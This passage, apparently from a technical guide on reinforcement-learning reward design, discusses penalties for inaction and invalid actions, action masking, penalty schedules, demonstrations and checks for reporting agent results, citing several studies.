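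Charging the agent at the end of the episode for leaving a jammed valve unrepaired works better. A failed attempt doesn't avoid this charge, and healthy pumps don't incur it. With a charge of d, an attempt is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{G + c + d}$$

A penalty of 1 for failing to act when action is required lowers the pump's threshold from 17% to 9%. It affects this choice in the same way as adding 1 to the reward for a successful repair. The disadvantage is that the designer has to know which cases require action.

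A penalty for omission makes sense when one specific action is right in every case. For example, an agent needs to read a patient's potassium level before deciding on treatment, whether or not the patient is healthy. The reward should require that lookup, because the agent could avoid a penalty for using no tools by calling any other tool. If the necessary action differs between cases, rewarding the outcome is safer.

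A reward can increase activity without increasing success, as Li and Shi found when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software and gave it credit for running tests and making edits. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode under the outcome reward alone to 6.5 on one seed and 11.4 on the other, but the model still solved essentially none of the tasks. Li and Shi acknowledge that some of the increase was inevitable because the model was rewarded for those actions. The same doubt applies to PokeRL's bonus for pressing varied buttons.

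### Masking invalid actions

If the penalty exists only to discourage invalid actions, the designer can often remove the actions instead. *Invalid action masking* sets the probability of every invalid action to zero before the agent chooses. If four actions each have a probability of 25% and one is invalid, masking it raises the other three to 33% each.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game where a worker gathers resources. The agent had to select a unit by its position on the map, and usually only two positions were valid. The mask covered the choice of unit but not all the other details of an action. The table gives average returns over four seeds. A return of 40 counts as solving the task.

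| Map size | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask removed for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.37 |

On the smallest map, retraining without the penalty would correctly show that a penalty of 1 caused the failure. On the larger maps, the agent fails with or without the penalty. A random choice of unit is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map but about 0.35% on the largest, so the agent rarely gets far enough to earn any reward.

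The action counts show that these agents fail in different ways. On the 10-by-10 map, the agent with no penalty chose an invalid unit about 193 times in a 200-step game. The penalised agents had learned to avoid invalid units almost completely, but they earned no more. Both kinds of agent need a mask or some other help with exploration, and reducing the penalty would not be enough.

An agent trained with a mask may not learn the rules that the mask enforces. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask for testing, the return fell on every map, and the agent made about 150 invalid requests per game on the largest one. The designer therefore needs an accurate mask in deployment as well as in training. The training update must also use the masked probabilities. When Huang and Ontañón used the mask to choose actions but ignored it in the update, training became much less stable, and solving the largest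 map took 49% of the training time instead of 18%.

Newer systems can use the same idea without changing the policy. For instance, the supervisor that Rice and colleagues added to their network defenders waited until an agent was free before sending it an instruction. For a language model, the software could offer only the tools that are currently valid. But a mask can't help when a valid action fails, as with the pump agent's repair attempts. Masking the no-op would be a mistake in any task where doing nothing is sometimes correct, because it would force the pump agent, for example, to act on healthy pumps.

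### When a small penalty helps

A penalty of 0.01 did better than no penalty on the smallest map. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) found a similar benefit in *Agentic-TTT*, where they trained a language model to decide whether to answer a question directly or first train itself further on related material. The model could take at most six actions per question, and the environment rejected invalid ones with an error message. With a penalty coefficient of 0.15 for invalid actions, the average score rose from 0.467 to 0.510, and the share of runs that used all six actions fell from 21.2% to 13.3%.

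Each rejected action counted as 0.5, so the penalty per action was only 0.075, half the coefficient, and the total could not exceed 0.30. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1. By comparison, the CyberBattleSim attacker that never chose "connect" lost a full point for each invalid request, with no reported limit.

Other details probably helped. The model had already learned from demonstrations, so it could often act correctly. Lu and Kankanhalli chose not to divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Doing so would have enlarged the penalty in groups where nothing else distinguished the runs.

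The evidence for a higher score is suggestive, since it comes from only three models trained with the penalty and three without. With so few models, the gain could be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.10. The reduction in exhausted runs is clearer.

The same study shows that penalising useful actions has a stronger effect on how often the agent acts. When Lu and Kankanhalli raised a separate penalty for computing time from 0 to 0.4, the share of questions the model answered directly rose from 11.8% to 39.8%. Moderate penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 cut computing by about 30% and gave slightly higher scores than no penalty, so some of the lost activity had been unnecessary. Because a higher share of direct answers isn't a failure in itself, the designer has to check whether the model still does the extra training on the questions that need it.

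### Raising the penalty gradually

A designer who needs a large penalty can introduce it after the agent has learned the task. For the pump, rearranging the break-even formula gives the largest penalty at which trying is still worthwhile:

$$c < \frac{pG}{1-p}$$

The limit on the penalty is about 0.05 when the agent succeeds 5% of the time, 0.2 when it succeeds one time in six, and 0.43 when it succeeds 30% of the time. The designer could therefore start with no penalty, measure the success rate regularly and keep the penalty well below the limit. A schedule based on the number of training steps is simpler, but it could introduce the full penalty before a slow learner succeeds often enough.

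Such a schedule would not work with versions of GRPO that divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because the division cancels any reduction in the penalty when every attempt fails. With these versions, the designer has to start the penalty at exactly zero or remove the division.

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* trains an agent in two stages, first for 2 million steps to guide two aircraft along their routes, then for 30 million steps with an added penalty for bringing the aircraft too close together. In 100 test episodes, the aircraft came closer than the required 5 nautical miles only once. This shows that such a schedule can work, but the paper doesn't compare it with applying the penalty from the start, so it doesn't show how much the delay contributed.

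### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations help because they raise the success rate before the penalty trains the agent to stop acting. If the pump agent could repair 30% of jammed valves after seeing demonstrations, an attempt would be worth +0.16 from the start instead of −0.14.

Demonstrations are essential when the agent would never discover the correct action on its own. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent must read an access file and request permission before it can write to a protected file. If it skips either step, the environment reports that the write succeeded but changes nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule, so every method that relied on reward alone stayed at zero success. After a single demonstration, the model learned the task perfectly, including on new examples.

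Reinforcement learning can then improve on the behaviour the agent has copied. Lu and Kankanhalli's model scored 0.256 when it always answered directly, 0.375 after learning from 177 demonstrations and 0.510 after reinforcement learning. But demonstrations can contain pauses like those that made Cowling's robot freeze, so the designer should count the idle steps in them before training.

### Correcting too far

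The air-traffic agent's average of 113 instructions per episode shows what can happen without any charge for acting. That many would burden pilots and crowd the radio. The researchers added this reward at every step:

$$r_a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n}{10} - 1 & \text{if } n < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here n is the number of six-second steps since the last instruction, and the total reward includes a quarter of this amount. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5 instructions. The new reward also included a bonus for giving fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the drop.

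The penalty affects when the agent gives instructions as well as how many. If n is 0 on the step of an instruction, the agent loses 5.5 points before weighting for one instruction followed by a minute without another. A second instruction adds 1 point to the loss if given on the next step, but 5.5 if given a minute later. The agent therefore learned to give instructions in bursts, such as seven turns of 10 degrees in a row. Software then combined each burst into a single command, which reduced the average to 7.2.

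This penalty didn't make the agent passive, because drifting off course is penalised more heavily. The agent loses 0.94 of reward for every step an aircraft is 10 nautical miles from its route, while an isolated instruction loses it about 1.4 in total after weighting. An instruction that brings the aircraft back therefore saves more reward than it loses within two steps. A designer can check any penalty this way, by comparing the reward lost by acting with the reward lost by leaving the problem alone.

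The right number of instructions also depends on the task. When the agent had to keep two aircraft apart as well as guide them, it gave an average of 81.2 instructions, even with a slightly heavier penalty and the software that combines commands. That could be too many, or the task could need them. Replacing some with no-ops would help show which.

### Checks to repeat after a repair

A repair can move the fault instead of removing it, so the designer should repeat the earlier checks with the new reward:

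- Calculate the returns of the idle, random, failing and competent trajectories, for both action-required and no-action cases.
- Run the null agent and a constant-action agent, and calculate their training rewards as well as their test scores.
- Count requested and executed actions by type of case, including effective no-ops.
- Measure action recall and the false-action rate.
- Repeat the training with several seeds, and test the policies without exploration noise.

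The designer should evaluate the old and new policies on the same test with the same scorer. If the designer has also corrected the scorer, they should rescore the old policy, because otherwise the improvement could come entirely from the change in scorer.

Small tests can mislead. When Cowling ran the same robot policy twice on the same ten placements, the number of successes differed by two on average, so a repaired agent that succeeds in six episodes out of ten instead of four may not have improved. Cowling also checked his written scores against the recordings and found errors in 27 of 1,340 episodes. Correcting them reduced the successes from 473 to 463.

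### What to publish with the score

Readers can judge whether an agent earned its score by acting only if they have the following information:

- every reward term and its size, with the discount factor, the time limit and the rules for ending an episode
- the scores of the null agent and a constant-action agent on the same test
- the number of action-required and no-action cases, with the method used to label them
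- action recall and the false-action rate, with margins of error
- the shares of no-ops, effective no-ops and invalid actions, by type of case
- results for every seed, including runs that collapsed into inaction
- any masks, demonstrations or penalty schedules, and whether the masks remained in place during testing
- the rule for removing idle frames and the share of the data that it removed
- whether the policy sampled its actions or always took the most likely one.

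The main results can be reported in a few sentences, such as these for the competent pump agent: "The agent scored 95% on 1,000 pumps, compared with 90% for a null agent and 10% for one that always attempts a repair. It repaired 80 of the 100 jammed valves and attempted needless repairs on 30 of the 900 healthy pumps."
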